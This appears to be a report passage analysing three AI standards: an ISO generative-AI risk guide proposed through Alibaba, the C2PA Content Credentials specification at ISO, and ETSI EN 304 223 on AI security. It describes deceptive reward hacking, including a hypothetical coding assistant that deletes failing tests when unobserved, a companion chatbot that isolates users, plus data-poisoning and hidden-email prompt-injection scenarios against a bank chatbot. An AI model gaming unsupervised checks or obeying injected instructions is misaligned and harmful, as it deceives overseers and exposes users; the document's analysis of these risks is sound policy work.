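The April form, ISO's *Guidance on addressing risks in generative AI systems* (2024), lists SAC, the Chinese national body, as the proposer and Qing An, who has an Alibaba email address, as the proposed project leader. Alibaba develops the Qwen family of AI models and runs one of China's largest cloud platforms. The proposal is for a Technical Specification, to be ready in 24 months.

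This was probably a working copy and not yet a formal request. The closing date for the vote is blank, and the proposer's contact details are marked "TBD". SC 42 met in Seoul two weeks later and launched ballots on four other proposals but not on this one, according to ISO/IEC's *Resolutions from the 13th SC 42 Plenary* (2024).

The proposal went through the working group's roadmapping group, which looks for gaps in the catalogue and suggests projects to fill them. Filip, the working group's convenor, lists David Wotton and Harm Ellens as the roadmapping group's leaders and says it met online six times between the April and October plenaries. The group had started by comparing SC 42's standards with the AI risk management framework of NIST, the US standards institute. By 26 June it had replaced an earlier outline with a new one.

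The outline's wording shows American influence. Two of its phrases, "dangerous or violent recommendations" and "obscene, degrading, and/or abusive content", are names of risks in the draft generative AI profile that NIST published at the end of April 2024. The public outline therefore already mixes sources, and we can't tell which sentences came from Alibaba or SAC.

SC 42 then held an internal ballot on whether to launch a new work item proposal (NP). BIS gives 19 September as the closing date. Filip reports 23 votes in favour, six against and eleven abstentions, or 79% in favour excluding abstentions. The proposal met more resistance than a specification about bias in the same report, which also drew eleven abstentions but only one vote against. Filip does not name the six countries that voted against or give their reasons.

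On 29 October the committee sent out the form for the real vote, ISO/IEC's *Guidance on addressing risks in generative AI systems* (2024).

| | Form of 8 April 2024 | Form of 29 October 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Proposer | SAC (China) | SC 42 |
| Contact | "TBD" | SC 42's committee manager, at ANSI in the United States |
| Project leader | Qing An, Alibaba | Qing An, Alibaba |
| Scope and justification | Three-part scope, long justification | The same |
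| Closing date for votes | Blank | 22 January 2025 |

### What the change of proposer means

China could have asked for a ballot in its own name. Going through the committee took about six months longer, but by the time of the ballot, 23 countries were already on record as wanting a vote, and people from other countries had worked on the outline. This was useful because five of the approving countries would also have to supply experts.

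The change means that SC 42 agreed to put the topic to a vote under its own name, not that it had approved the project, let alone the outline. An remained project leader, and the leader has more influence over the first drafts than whoever is listed as the proposer.

A side effect is that the October form obscures the proposal's origin. It lists a committee as the proposer and an American as the contact, so for a country that received only this form, the only hint that the idea came from China would have been An's email address. When BSI asked the British public for comments, it reprinted the proposal's scope and purpose but left out the proposer, the project leader and the outline.

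The committee followed the usual procedure for work that its own groups have prepared. That procedure makes ballot forms poor evidence of who starts AI standards. TS 8200, which also had a Chinese editor, may have a similar history.

### Planned and actual dates

SC 42 has not published the ballot result, but the proposal must have passed, because the project exists. The table shows the plan from the two forms and the dates that national and international bodies have since recorded.

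| Step | Plan | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| First working draft | 20 January 2025 | Not public |
| Ballot closes | 22 January 2025 | January 2025 |
| Project starts | 27 January 2025 (first meeting) | 12 February 2025 |
| ISO registers the project at the working draft stage | – | 21 July 2025 |
| Committee draft goes out for comment | 20 August 2025 | 8 May 2026 |
| Final draft | 20 July 2026 | No public record |
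| Publication | 20 January 2027 | Open |

The start date comes from DIN, the German national body, and the July 2025 date from ISO/IEC (2025). No public document explains the five months between them. ISO/IEC (2026) dates the committee draft to 8 May 2026, eight and a half months late. Before the ballot, on 6 October 2024, ISO/IEC had registered the same title as TS 25471, a proposal that seems never to have progressed.

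The schedule was too optimistic from the start. According to the April form, experts would receive a first working draft two days before the ballot closed. The group would then have had less than seven months to reach a committee draft, and the outline was still empty under its headings on risk analysis, treatment and controls. The drafters also wanted to take their definition of generative AI from an amendment to SC 42's terminology standard, and that amendment was unfinished in June 2026, according to ISO.

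The latest stage on public record is 30.20, from ISO's June 2026 list, which means the committee draft was out for comment. The comment period can last at most sixteen weeks, so it must have ended by late August. Because the text is a Technical Specification, it then needs only one eight-week ballot among the P-members, but a ballot that opened in early December 2026 would still close at the end of January 2027, after the planned publication date. If the project takes as long after approval as TS 8200 did, ISO will publish it around October 2027.

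By then the outline's description of the technology will be more than three years old. The outline mentions AI agents once, as a benefit that generated content makes possible, and its list of risk sources does not include systems that act on their own over many steps. The working group may have added them since.

### Models that behave differently when unsupervised

The core of the outline is a list of eight objectives that an organisation should consider when it identifies risks. They cover human autonomy, catastrophic threats, large-scale manipulation, accuracy, privacy and copyright, transparency, fairness and security. The outline notes whether each objective is new, or an old one that generative AI changes or makes more important.

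Under human autonomy, the proposal recommends that organisations "avoid uncontrollable model autonomy" and gives two examples. The first is deceptive reward hacking. Developers often train a model by rewarding outputs that people or automatic checks rate highly, and a model can learn to get the reward without doing what its developers wanted. In the deceptive version, it learns to act one way under human supervision and another way without it. A hypothetical coding assistant might fix bugs properly when a reviewer reads its work but delete the failing tests when no one does.

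The second example is auto-induced distributional shift, in which a model changes the inputs it will receive later. Suppose a companion chatbot gets higher ratings from lonely users than from busy ones. Without anyone intending it, the chatbot could learn to discourage people from seeing their friends, because that makes more of its users lonely, even though each reply might look harmless on its own.

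Standards committees rarely put problems like these in an outline. The outline lists deceptive reward hacking twice, the second time as a new source of risk from reinforcement learning with human feedback, which trains a model using people's ratings. It assigns the problem to the data provider, the developer of the foundation model (the large general model that others adapt) and whoever fine-tunes it. These are the right people, since they control the training.

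However, the drafters did not apply this idea to testing. Their table of risk sources lists the risk from testing only as the same as in conventional AI. That can't be right if a model may act differently under supervision, because a test is a form of supervision. A conventional image classifier that passes a good test will do about as well on similar images afterwards, but a model that has learned to recognise when it is being evaluated may not. The obvious addition would be to recommend comparing a model's behaviour in tests with logs of its real use, or hiding from it which tasks are tests.

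### "No catastrophic threat"

The outline's second objective is "No catastrophic threat to human, society and environment by generated knowledge". The drafters mark it as new, so they did not think SC 42's existing standards covered it. Three points follow:

- effects on ethics and morality, including the spread of uniform views, "value lock-in" (a society getting stuck with one set of values) and obscene or abusive content;
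- effects on the safety and stability of society, such as easier access to information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and help with hacking, malware and phishing;
- effects on people, including mass-produced false information and emotional entanglement with AI systems that leads to coercion or manipulation.

The point about weapons is the most important for serious harm. According to the justification in both forms, easy access to knowledge could let malicious users harm society without specialised training, but it also makes research more productive. Both are true, and balancing them is hard. A model that refuses every question about viruses is useless to a vaccine laboratory, while one that answers all of them could help somebody start an epidemic. The outline includes no method for finding a balance.

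The objective also mixes very different harms. Obscene content is a problem but hardly a catastrophic one, and an organisation working through this list could spend most of its effort on it and still believe it had dealt with catastrophic risk. The objective's title mentions the environment, but none of its three points does. The title of the next objective, "societal-scale specification gaming", doesn't match its content either. Specification gaming usually means that a system meets the letter of its goal in a way its designers did not want, but this objective uses the term for incitement, addiction and encouragement of self-harm.

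Some of the objectives also conflict. Under accuracy, generated content needs to align with "mainstream social values and objective laws". ("Objective laws" is probably a literal translation of a Chinese expression for the way the world works, not a reference to legislation.) Under fairness, content should match the various preferences in society, and under catastrophic threats, organisations should look out for value lock-in. In a country with one official view of a subject, a company could meet the accuracy objective only by ignoring the other two. Countries normally challenge passages like this at the committee stage.

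### Three uses of "shall"

The outline uses "shall", the verb for requirements, three times, all in the points on catastrophic threats, which each begin "Generated knowledge shall fully consider". The project's title describes it as guidance, and nothing in the scope goes further. A Technical Specification may contain requirements, but readers do not expect them in a guide.

The sentences on the most serious risks would require nothing in practice, although they use the strongest verb. Their subject is generated knowledge, which can't consider anything, and they don't mention a company or person. "Fully consider" is also weak, because someone can consider a risk fully and then accept it. An auditor would have no way to establish that a generated paragraph about nerve agents had broken the requirement to consider its influence on society.

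For comparison, an invented requirement might read: "The foundation model developer shall test, before release, whether the model gives people without training substantial help in making a chemical or biological weapon, and shall record the result." It specifies who is responsible, what they must do and by when. Even with "should" in place of both uses of "shall", it would give a developer more guidance than the outline does.

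Using "should" here in the published text would do little to weaken it, though critics may disagree, because the editors would only be removing a requirement that never bound anyone. A better test is whether the final text assigns a particular action to a particular organisation.

In the proposal's outline, Clause 7 has sixteen headings, for assessing the consequences and the likelihood of failure for each of the eight objectives, but no text under any of them. The clauses on risk treatment and on controls are also only headings. The proposers justified the project by saying that ISO/IEC 42001 has no controls for generative AI, and that existing guidance on AI risk management lacks specific consequences and likelihood factors. The outline gives the guide's goals, but the material meant to fill those gaps was written later, out of public view.

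For biological weapons, a useful version of clause 7 might call for an organisation to estimate how much harm one successful attack could do, and to test how much more a novice achieves with the model than with a search engine. The clause on controls could then recommend different measures depending on the results, from filtering dangerous material out of the training data to not releasing the model.

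### Who has to deal with malicious users

Besides risks, the outline is about responsibilities. The proposers state in both forms that no existing standard defines who has to deal with which risk of generative AI, and that it is inefficient to make people responsible at a stage where they have no means of controlling the risk. The outline therefore matches risk sources to "stakeholders", the various parties in the supply chain. These are the main entries:

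| Risk source | Stakeholders in the outline |
|---|---|
| Training data, learning algorithm, data annotation, human feedback | Data provider, foundation model developer, fine-tuned model developer |
| Testing | AI developer, evaluator, auditor |
| Harmful user input and outside data, such as hidden instructions | AI provider, data provider, AI customer |
| Generated content, malicious use, lack of transparency | AI provider, regulators |

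The outline uses "AI provider" to mean a company that offers a platform, service or product to users. It therefore makes malicious use a matter for providers and regulators, and leaves out the model developer. The outline explains why in an example of how accountability can go wrong. According to the example, managing malicious users is "challenging on the generative model layer", so the provider layer has to do it, and it is unreasonable to hold any single stakeholder accountable for what such users do.

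This favours companies that develop a model and leave others to run it, most clearly those that publish the model's weights, the learned numbers that anyone can download and use. Alibaba does this with many of its Qwen models, as do several other Chinese, European and American companies. The burden moves to the firms that build services on these models, many of which are small and know much less about the model than its developer does. A company that serves its own model directly to the public gains far less because it is both developer and provider. Alibaba would benefit as a publisher of weights, but its cloud business would take on the provider's duties.

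We don't know whether Alibaba's interests explain the passage. Engineers with no thought of the company's legal exposure could easily have written it, and the roadmapping group had already reworked the outline by June. But an Alibaba employee was to lead the drafting, so the other countries had good reason to examine this table closely.

The best argument for the passage is that a model has no information about who is using it. A nurse, a novelist and a terrorist could all ask the same question about how a pathogen spreads. The provider has the user's account and history, and perhaps a payment card. Someone who wants to make a poison could spread the work over forty harmless-looking questions in three weeks. The model may process each question separately, with no reason to refuse any of them. The provider can look at all forty together, ask the customer what they are for, close the account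 and call the police. A developer whose model runs on another company's servers can do none of this. If a standard made the developer responsible anyway, the likely result would be paperwork, or models that refuse so much that legitimate users stop using them.

This is a convincing argument that providers must do a great deal, but it fails to justify leaving developers out, for two reasons.

First, some people who use a model have no provider. Anyone who downloads the weights can run the model on their own computer, with no account to close and nobody reading the logs. Under the outline, only regulators would be responsible for managing these users, and a voluntary ISO guide has no authority over regulators. The developer's decisions before release matter most when the weights are published, because nobody can take the model back afterwards.

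Second, several of the best measures exist only at the model layer. The developer decides what goes into the training data, whether to test for dangerous abilities, how the model learns to refuse, and whether to release it. A small firm that rents the model can't repeat this work. The outline itself includes one such measure in its entry on data annotation, which is assigned to developers. People label bad examples so that training teaches the model to recognise harmful requests.

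So the drafters knew that measures at the model layer can help address malicious use, and the working group could reflect this by adding "foundation model developer" to one row of the table. The sentence about not holding a single stakeholder accountable would support this change, because it is a reason to share the duty among everyone who can reduce the risk.

Even a voluntary guide could affect who is held liable for an attack. If someone used a downloaded model to help carry one out, the model's developer could cite an international document that makes the provider responsible for malicious use. A court would not have to accept that argument, but it might give the document some weight as evidence of normal industry practice.

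The wording also makes the table's purpose unclear. The heading above it refers to stakeholders *responsible* for addressing risks, but the table's title and the scope refer to stakeholders *facing* them. These are different groups. The people who face the risk of a chemical attack, for example, are those who live nearby, and the table does not list them. If the final text keeps "facing", a company could reasonably claim that the table assigns no duties to anyone.

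### What the committee draft keeps

Public sources do not show whether the committee draft of May 2026 keeps any of this text. Neither the draft nor the countries' comments on it are public. BSI invites comments on the project through its committee ART/1 but does not display the draft. DIN names the German group that follows the work but does not provide any text either. No participant appears to have published an account of the drafting.

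Only the project's title, document type and scope are public, and none of them has changed since April 2024. The project is still a guide, and its scope still covers objectives, risk sources, stakeholders "facing" the risks, and guidance on analysis, treatment and controls. The scope is broad enough that the working group could have replaced the objective on catastrophic threats with a milder one, or added detailed tests for weapons knowledge, without changing its wording.

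Outsiders may have to wait for publication to find out. When a standard reaches the Draft International Standard stage, national bodies often open the draft to the public, as DIN did with the one on nudging. A Technical Specification skips that stage, so only members of national committees and liaison organisations are sure to see the text before it goes on sale. Anyone else who cares about the row on malicious use would have to join a national committee or know a member.

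Some of the missing measures could also end up in other documents. The proposers planned from the start to refer to separate standards for security and privacy instead of writing their own text. SC 42 has since begun projects on red teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave, and on the data that organisations should report after an AI incident. Both were working drafts in June 2026. If the red-teaming document covers tests for dangerous abilities, TS 25568 could refer to it in a single line, but developers would still need to know that they are responsible for running those tests.

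## Content Credentials: an industry consortium's specification at ISO

Content Credentials are signed records, attached to a photo, video, sound file or document, that describe where it came from and how it was edited. A camera can write one when it takes a picture, and an image generator can write one that marks its output as AI-made. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a consortium of technology and media companies, develops the specification and publishes it for free. C2PA sent it to ISO in 2024, where it became project 22144. ISO/IEC TS 25568 started as an outline with empty headings, but the C2PA specification was a finished text that companies had already built into products when ISO's members had to vote on it.

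### From consortium to ISO

C2PA grew out of Adobe's Content Authenticity Initiative and Project Origin, which the BBC and Microsoft ran. C2PA launched on 22 February 2021, according to C2PA (2026), and published a first draft of its specification that September. The Content Authenticity Initiative's *Announcing the C2PA Draft Specification* (2021) reports that a technical working group wrote the draft in eight months, with contributions from Adobe, Arm, the BBC, Intel, Microsoft, Twitter and Truepic, which makes tools for verifying photos. Version 1.0 followed in January 2022.

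In August 2024, Parsons and Rosenthol told a group of web standards experts that C2PA had sent its draft of version 2.1 to ISO for fast track, the procedure for finished texts (*Content Credentials & the C2PA*, 2024). The draft went to TC 171/SC 2, which is responsible for document file formats and the authenticity of information, rather than to SC 42, the AI committee.

TC 171/SC 2 is also responsible for PDF, a format that Adobe invented. The PDF Association, an industry body, runs the committee's secretariat for ANSI, and Rosenthol, who works for Adobe, has co-chaired several of the association's working groups. Adobe, a founder of C2PA, therefore knew the committee well. In June 2026 ISO listed the committee as having 22 participating members, 13 observers and a working group on content provenance. It also listed C2PA as a category A liaison, which allows C2PA to propose documents.

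In October 2024, C2PA (2024) expected the specification to become an ISO standard in early 2025. The 165-page Draft International Standard (DIS) came out in January 2025. DIN sells it for about 151 euros (*Authenticity of Information*, 2025), although C2PA's own text is free.

The draft did not go through as planned. DIN's project page listed it as ISO/DIS 22144 in January 2025, but by July DIN's *Authenticity of information* listed it as ISO/CD 22144, and the DIN page still used that number a year later. ISO has not published the result of the vote, but the project probably went back to the committee draft (CD) stage, either because the draft failed or because countries asked for changes that the fast track did not allow.

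One public objection came from ASIS&T, a professional association for information science, which voted no in March 2025 although it was happy with the technical details. Its complaints, listed in *ISO/DIS 22144, Authenticity of Information*, were about the references. The draft cited an outdated version of Dublin Core, a common vocabulary for describing documents, and gave years for some standards but not others. An editor could easily fix both problems. ASIS&T is not a national body, so its vote could at most have influenced a country's position.

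Patents may be a harder problem. *Working Group Reports* (Fanning, 2025), a presentation of the PDF Association's work, lists "Resolve the Patent issues!" as the future plan for provenance but doesn't explain the issues. C2PA's members have promised to make their contributions available free of charge, but that promise doesn't cover patents held by companies outside the coalition.

A second ISO project, 32008, adapts Content Credentials to PDF and depends on ISO 22144. The committee draft of ISO 22144 was out for comment until 27 August 2025, according to *Authenticity of information*, a page from the Serbian standards body ISS. If ISO applies its new 36-month limit to projects already under way, ISO 22144 has until about October 2027 to reach its final draft.

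### One photograph, step by step

Suppose a newspaper photographer takes a picture of a flooded street with a camera that supports Content Credentials.

1. **Claims.** The camera writes a few statements about the picture, called assertions, such as the time, the place and the fact that a camera captured it. The signed collection of assertions is the "manifest".
2. **Hash.** The camera calculates a hash from the image data, a short string of characters that works like a fingerprint. Changing a single pixel produces a completely different hash, and nobody can in practice make a second picture with the same one. The hash goes into the manifest and ties it to this picture.
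3. **Signature.** The camera signs the manifest with a secret key. A certificate links that key to the camera's maker or model, and a certification authority vouches for the certificate.
4. **Edit.** At the newspaper, an editor crops the picture and uses an AI tool to remove a lamp post. The editing program adds a second manifest with a new hash. This lists the original as an "ingredient", records both changes and carries the program's own signature. The editor also deletes the location to protect a resident, and the new manifest records that deletion.
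5. **Check.** A reader's browser or a verification website recalculates the hash, checks the signature, and looks up the certification authority on a trust list. Parsons and Rosenthol call a manifest "well-formed" if it is complete and all the hashes match, and "valid" if its signer is also on one of the viewer's trust lists.

The reader does not have the original photo. C2PA's *FAQs* explain that without it, the software can confirm that the editing program checked the original's credentials but cannot repeat the full check.

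| What somebody does to the published photo | What the reader's software finds |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Valid credentials that list the camera, the crop and the AI edit |
| Paints in a rescue boat and leaves the old manifest in place | The hash doesn't match |
| Paints in the boat and signs the new file with a homemade certificate | Well-formed, but the signer is unknown |
| Takes a screenshot and posts it | No credentials |
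| Shows a fake flood on a large screen and photographs it with a trusted camera | Valid credentials |

C2PA's claim in its FAQs that faking credentials would mean breaking current cryptography is true of forging a signature, but the person in the last row doesn't need to forge anything. Camera makers know about this problem, and Sony's cameras can check whether the subject was three-dimensional or a flat image on a screen, according to its *Camera Authenticity Solution* (2026).

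The integrity checks have gaps as well. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026), a security study, finds that the specification's only security claims are that a conforming checker can detect tampering with the credentials and changes to certain parts of the file. The study argues that a checker should also detect changes to any other part, including ordinary metadata, and that two conforming checkers should always reach the same verdict. If checkers don't have to detect changes to the rest of the file, somebody could alter an unsigned caption on the flood photo and the photo's credentials might still show as valid.

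### Who pays, who votes and who keeps the list

C2PA is part of the Joint Development Foundation, a Linux Foundation body that provides standard legal agreements for such projects. C2PA's charter sets three levels of membership. The numbers come from C2PA's *Membership* page in November 2026.

| Level | Members | Fee | Rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering | 11 | Yes | All working groups, and one seat and vote on the steering committee |
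| General | 37 | Yes | All working groups, but no seat on the steering committee |
| Contributor | Hundreds | Not required by the charter | Working groups chosen by the steering committee, with no part in three-quarters votes |

Companies can apply for general membership, but can become steering members only by invitation. The steering committee tries to decide by consensus. If it can't, a decision needs votes from three quarters of the members who attended at least two of its last four meetings. If all eleven members qualify, that is nine votes, so any three can block a decision.

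The eleven steering committee members are Adobe, Amazon, the BBC, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Publicis, Sony, TikTok and Truepic. Arm, Intel and Twitter (now X) were on the committee in 2021 and now appear at lower membership levels. Most current committee members offer AI tools that generate images or video, and several run the platforms where people see those images and videos. WITNESS, a human rights group that works with video, is a general member, and the Partnership on AI is a contributor. Both can argue in the working groups for changes, but neither has a vote on the steering committee.

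The steering committee also governs the trust list. Trust over IP's *The C2PA Conformance Program* (2025) describes the committee as the "governing authority". A task force runs the programme, and certification authorities and product makers have to follow its rules. A company, which doesn't need to be a C2PA member, submits its product for evaluation and can then buy a certificate from an authority on the list. Each authority sets its own price.

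Anyone can build the specification into a free camera app. But if the developer doesn't complete the evaluation, the app's photos will look to most viewers like the ones with the homemade certificate. Viewers may also use other lists, such as the list of verified news publishers kept by IPTC, the news industry's technical standards body.

Someone has to keep a list of trusted signers, because a system that accepted every signer would also accept forgers. If thieves copied a camera maker's signing key, the keeper of the list would have to react within hours, which an ISO committee that votes over several weeks could not do. A small central body is therefore reasonable, but it doesn't have to be made up of the companies whose products it approves.

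C2PA would keep control of the list after ISO publication. Countries also have less influence over the text than the ballot rules suggest. If the project is back at the committee stage, they can now ask for specific changes, but C2PA has kept revising its specification in the meantime. *Content Credentials* (2026) is version 2.3, dated 5 January 2026, and version 2.4 has followed.

After publication, the ISO working group would formally maintain the standard, but C2PA would still own and update its own specification. Product makers have good reason to follow C2PA's version, since C2PA decides which products get certificates. For example, if Germany persuaded the ISO committee to require a warning whenever a manifest is missing, and C2PA didn't adopt the change, a manufacturer could follow the ISO text, which few products would implement, or the C2PA version, which would let its product qualify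 for a certificate.

A vendor that dislikes C2PA's terms can also choose not to use the system. Apple is not on the member list. InfoQ's *Apple Reference Image Signs Photos at the Sensor* (2026) reports that a camera mode on the iPhone 18 Pro signs the image data at the sensor and then develops the picture on Apple's servers under an Apple signature. Because ISO standards are voluntary, publishing one can't prevent two incompatible systems.

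### What C2PA left out

A valid manifest is evidence about a file's history, but it doesn't establish whether a picture is true. A real photo of a 2019 flood can have a valid manifest and still carry a false caption saying it shows a flood in 2026. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* criticises C2PA's supporters for sometimes overstating what the technology delivers, which could lead lawmakers to rely on it too much.

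C2PA itself also removed parts of the specification before ISO's members voted on it. In version 2.0 it dropped all references to the identity of people and organisations, along with an assertion that let creators ask AI companies not to train on their work. A separate group now handles both as extensions.

Signing is also voluntary, which matters most for preventing harm. The specification has many strict requirements for building and checking a manifest, but AI companies don't have to attach one. Someone who wants to deceive people can use a generator that doesn't attach manifests, so viewers can't tell from a missing credential whether a picture is real.

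### How much survives online

According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), screenshots, re-encoding and most upload paths strip the credentials. Platforms re-encode a picture when they compress it to save space. The newspaper's flood photo could therefore lose its history the first time a reader shares it.

C2PA's remedy is "durable" credentials. The signer adds an invisible watermark to the picture, or stores a fingerprint of it, and a viewer's software can use either one to find a copy of the manifest online. This works only if the signer took that extra step, somebody still stores the manifest, and the viewer's software looks for it. A watermark also has to survive the same compression.

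Little public testing has examined what viewers see. PetaPixel's *Thanks to a Disjointed Rollout, C2PA Content Credentials Look Stuck* (2025) describes a two-week trial of a browser extension that displays credentials on web pages. The photography site found the extension "mostly useless" but blamed the patchy rollout across cameras, phones and software. The trial did not identify which platforms had removed credentials or which pictures had never had any. A better test would upload the same signed photo to ten platforms, download it again and check both the file and the label that users see.

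Meta, TikTok and Google, which all sit on the C2PA steering committee, could improve the result by keeping credentials on their own platforms. A requirement to do so might have kept some platforms out of C2PA. Without one, companies that shape the specification can still discard the credentials.

### Privacy

Credentials that survive can also harm people. Masnick (2026) retells a scenario from a report by WITNESS, which generally supports AI transparency rules. A documentary filmmaker uses editing software with C2PA support because her distributors require it, and she entered her name, email address and country when she installed it. Later she records evidence of corporate wrongdoing and wants to send it anonymously to investigative reporters. If the software puts her details into the credentials, the footage reveals who she is, even though she never used AI.

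C2PA replies in its FAQs that the core specification does not support attributing content to individuals or organisations, and that the groups developing extensions to do this understand the risks of revealing a creator's identity. But C2PA also says there that a manifest can include ordinary photo metadata, which often has a field for the creator's name. A program can therefore record a name without using an identity extension.

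The other safeguard is redaction, as with the flood photo's location. It helps only if the filmmaker knows that her details are in the file, and the new manifest still shows that somebody removed something. She could also remove all the credentials, but then the reporters would lose the signed evidence that her footage is genuine. Software makers could spare her that choice by leaving names out unless the user adds them to a particular file.

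## ETSI EN 304 223: a British code on AI security becomes a European standard

ETSI EN 304 223 is a European Standard on protecting AI systems from attackers. Its 13 principles contain 72 provisions, which range from staff training to the deletion of old models. Nearly all of the wording comes from a voluntary code that the British government published in January 2025. ETSI issued the text as a Technical Specification eleven weeks later and as a European Standard by the end of the year. The C2PA specification was also finished when its sponsor submitted it, but it has been at ISO since 2024.

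### From consultation to European Standard

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) wrote the first text, based on guidelines that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre published with its American counterpart in November 2023 and that agencies from 18 countries co-signed. DSIT published a draft code with twelve principles in *A call for views on the cyber security of AI*, where it also announced that the final version would go to ETSI as the basis of a global standard.

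The draft dealt with attacks that ordinary software security doesn't fully cover. In data poisoning, for example, an attacker plants harmful material in the data used to train a model. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in a document or web page that an AI system later reads.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 15 May to 9 August 2024 | Public consultation on the draft code |
| 31 January 2025 | DSIT publishes the code, now with 13 principles |
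| 15 April 2025 | ETSI completes Technical Specification TS 104 223 |
| 8 September to 8 December 2025 | National consultations and vote on the European Standard |
| 8 December 2025 | ETSI adopts EN 304 223 |
| 30 September 2026 | Deadline for countries to publish it and withdraw conflicting standards |

DSIT received 123 responses. According to DSIT's *Government response on AI cyber security* (2025), 80% of those who answered the question supported the plan for a code and an ETSI standard, and support for each principle ranged from 83% to 90%. But few responses came from the countries that would later have to adopt the text. Of the 72 organisations that gave their location, 54% were British, 26% were North American, and only 7%, about five organisations, were from the rest of Europe.

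### How ETSI's rules differ from ISO's

Companies and public bodies join ETSI directly, and ETSI (2026) reports more than 900 members from over 60 countries. According to ETSI's *Standards making process*, four members can propose a project, which the relevant committee must then agree to, whereas ISO holds a ballot of countries.

The committee that drafts an ETSI Technical Specification also approves it, and the secretariat then edits the language and publishes it. There is no vote by countries, as there would be at ISO, or by the rest of ETSI's membership. ETSI's Securing Artificial Intelligence committee could therefore approve TS 104 223 on its own.

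ETSI can adopt a European Standard only if 71% of the votes, weighted by country, are in favour. National standards organisations consult in their own countries and then vote, all in one procedure. ETSI has not announced the count for EN 304 223. If a committee makes technical changes in response to comments, the countries have to vote again. ETSI adopted this standard on the day the vote closed, so it probably made no technical changes at that stage.

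The European Commission had not requested the standard. If it had, only the national bodies of EU member states could have voted, which would have excluded the UK. Because it did not, companies that follow EN 304 223 are not presumed to comply with the AI Act. JTC 21 is preparing a separate cybersecurity standard for that purpose.

Slovenia published its edition, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2026), on 6 January 2026, well before the deadline. Use of the standard remains voluntary. ETSI has written guidance on checking whether a system conforms to it.

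### What changed at ETSI

Very little changed between DSIT's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) and ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), the European Standard. In the 72 provisions, no "shall" became a "should" or vice versa. In both texts, 49 provisions contain at least one requirement and 23 contain only recommendations.

ETSI removed "UK" from the definition of end-users and explained how the roles in the standard relate to those in the AI Act. The April 2025 specification of the same title listed 21 outside documents as necessary for applying it, including frameworks from Google, Amazon and OpenAI. The European Standard lists them only as further reading. The change makes little practical difference, because no provision directs users to follow these documents, but it avoids the impression that a European Standard depends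 on a company's own policy.

Some mistakes also remain in the standard. It defines "affected entities" as people and technologies "not directly affected" by AI systems, though DSIT presumably meant "indirectly affected". DSIT added this definition after the consultation, so respondents never saw it. The definition of end-users still refers to "the voluntary Code". The provision on checking data refers to another clause for rules on open source, but that clause has none. DSIT's 2024 draft had a similar cross-reference, which the 2025 code dropped, so ETSI's drafters seem to have worked partly from an older version.

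These slips are harmless in practice, but they suggest that few people read the text closely on its way through ETSI.

### What changed in the consultation

The important changes came earlier, when DSIT revised its draft after the consultation.

| Subject | Draft of May 2024 | Code of January 2025 and EN 304 223 |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards on a model's outputs | Shall exist outside the AI model | Replaced by provisions on human oversight, mostly "should" |
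| Restoring a system to a known good state | Shall be possible | Should be possible; recovery plans shall cover attacks on AI |
| Red teaming or other adversarial testing | Should be part of evaluations | Not mentioned |
| Reviewing staff training on AI security | Shall happen at least every six months | Shall happen regularly |
| Fingerprints (hashes) for checking that model files are genuine | Should be in the documentation | Developers shall release them |
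| Telling users about limitations and likely failures | Should | Shall |
| Withstanding attacks, unexpected inputs and system failure | No general provision | Shall be part of the design |
| Deleting data when a system is retired | No provision | Shall |

DSIT explained that some respondents had misunderstood the principle containing the output safeguards and others had found it too burdensome. It dropped red teaming because some respondents thought the testing provisions were too prescriptive and there was no agreed international framework for red teaming. SC 42's red-teaming project could eventually provide one.

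System operators, the organisations that run an AI system, now "shall" apply controls to the risks they identify, where the draft had "should". This is stricter only in wording, because operators may take account of cost and their own tolerance for risk, so they largely decide what they have to do, as with ISO/IEC 42001.

The remaining recommendations are concentrated in the three principles on human oversight, testing and monitoring, where 11 of the 15 provisions contain no "shall", compared with 12 of the other 57. The standard is much stricter about plans, inventories and documents than about finding out how a system behaves. The main exception is that developers and operators must test systems for security before release and deployment.

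### Training data: from checking to documenting

The 2024 draft required developers to validate that public training data would not compromise their security, and recommended monitoring the sources for changes. In the final text, developers "shall" document how they obtained public data, where it came from and how the model uses it. They "should" record at least the source, such as the address of each web page, and the date and time they collected it.

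Suppose a company trains a coding assistant on 400 million web pages. An attacker buys an abandoned programming site and, from 3 March, fills it with examples that use insecure software. A year later, a researcher exposes the attack.

If the company followed the recommendation, it can look up the site and find that it copied the pages on 20 February, before the attack. If it recorded only that it had used a public collection of web pages from that spring, it has arguably met the requirement, but it can't tell whether its model learned from the poisoned pages. The standard says that detailed records let developers identify such attacks, but it only recommends keeping those records and doesn't require it.

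DSIT had a good reason to give up the validation requirement. Nobody can show that 400 million pages contain no hidden attack, and the final text states that developers usually discover poisoning after training, if at all. An auditor can check a record much more easily, and developers must still check and clean the data they can access. But a program that downloads web pages can record the address and time automatically, so making that record mandatory would have added little work for large developers. Smaller firms that adapt somebody else's model would have needed an exemption for data they never saw.

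### Monitoring: keeping a log and reading it

In the draft, system operators "should" log all inputs and outputs. In the final text, they "shall" log system and user actions, to help with security compliance, investigations and repairs, and "should" analyse the logs for anomalies and unexpected behaviour. Operators and developers "should" also monitor performance over time, and the system's internal states where that would help.

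Suppose a bank has a chatbot that reads customers' emails and can look up accounts. An attacker sends an email with instructions in white text on a white background, and the chatbot starts sending other customers' balances to the attacker. The chatbot normally looks up 40 accounts a night, but that night it looks up 900.

The bank must keep a log to conform, but if nobody opens that log for three months, it has only ignored a recommendation. Its auditor could not fault it for this, although customers are as exposed as they would be with no log.

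The new wording also changes what the log contains. A bank that records "email received, account looked up, reply sent" has logged actions but not the text of the email. That is better for privacy, but investigators might see what the chatbot did but not find the hidden instructions that caused it. DSIT said the phrase "inputs and outputs" had confused people. It did not explain why logging became a requirement while analysing the logs remained a recommendation.

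A requirement to read logs needs some minimum, such as an automatic alert when activity is ten times the usual level. DSIT had removed time limits from the code to avoid being too prescriptive, and such a minimum would probably have met the same objection.

### Why it was quick

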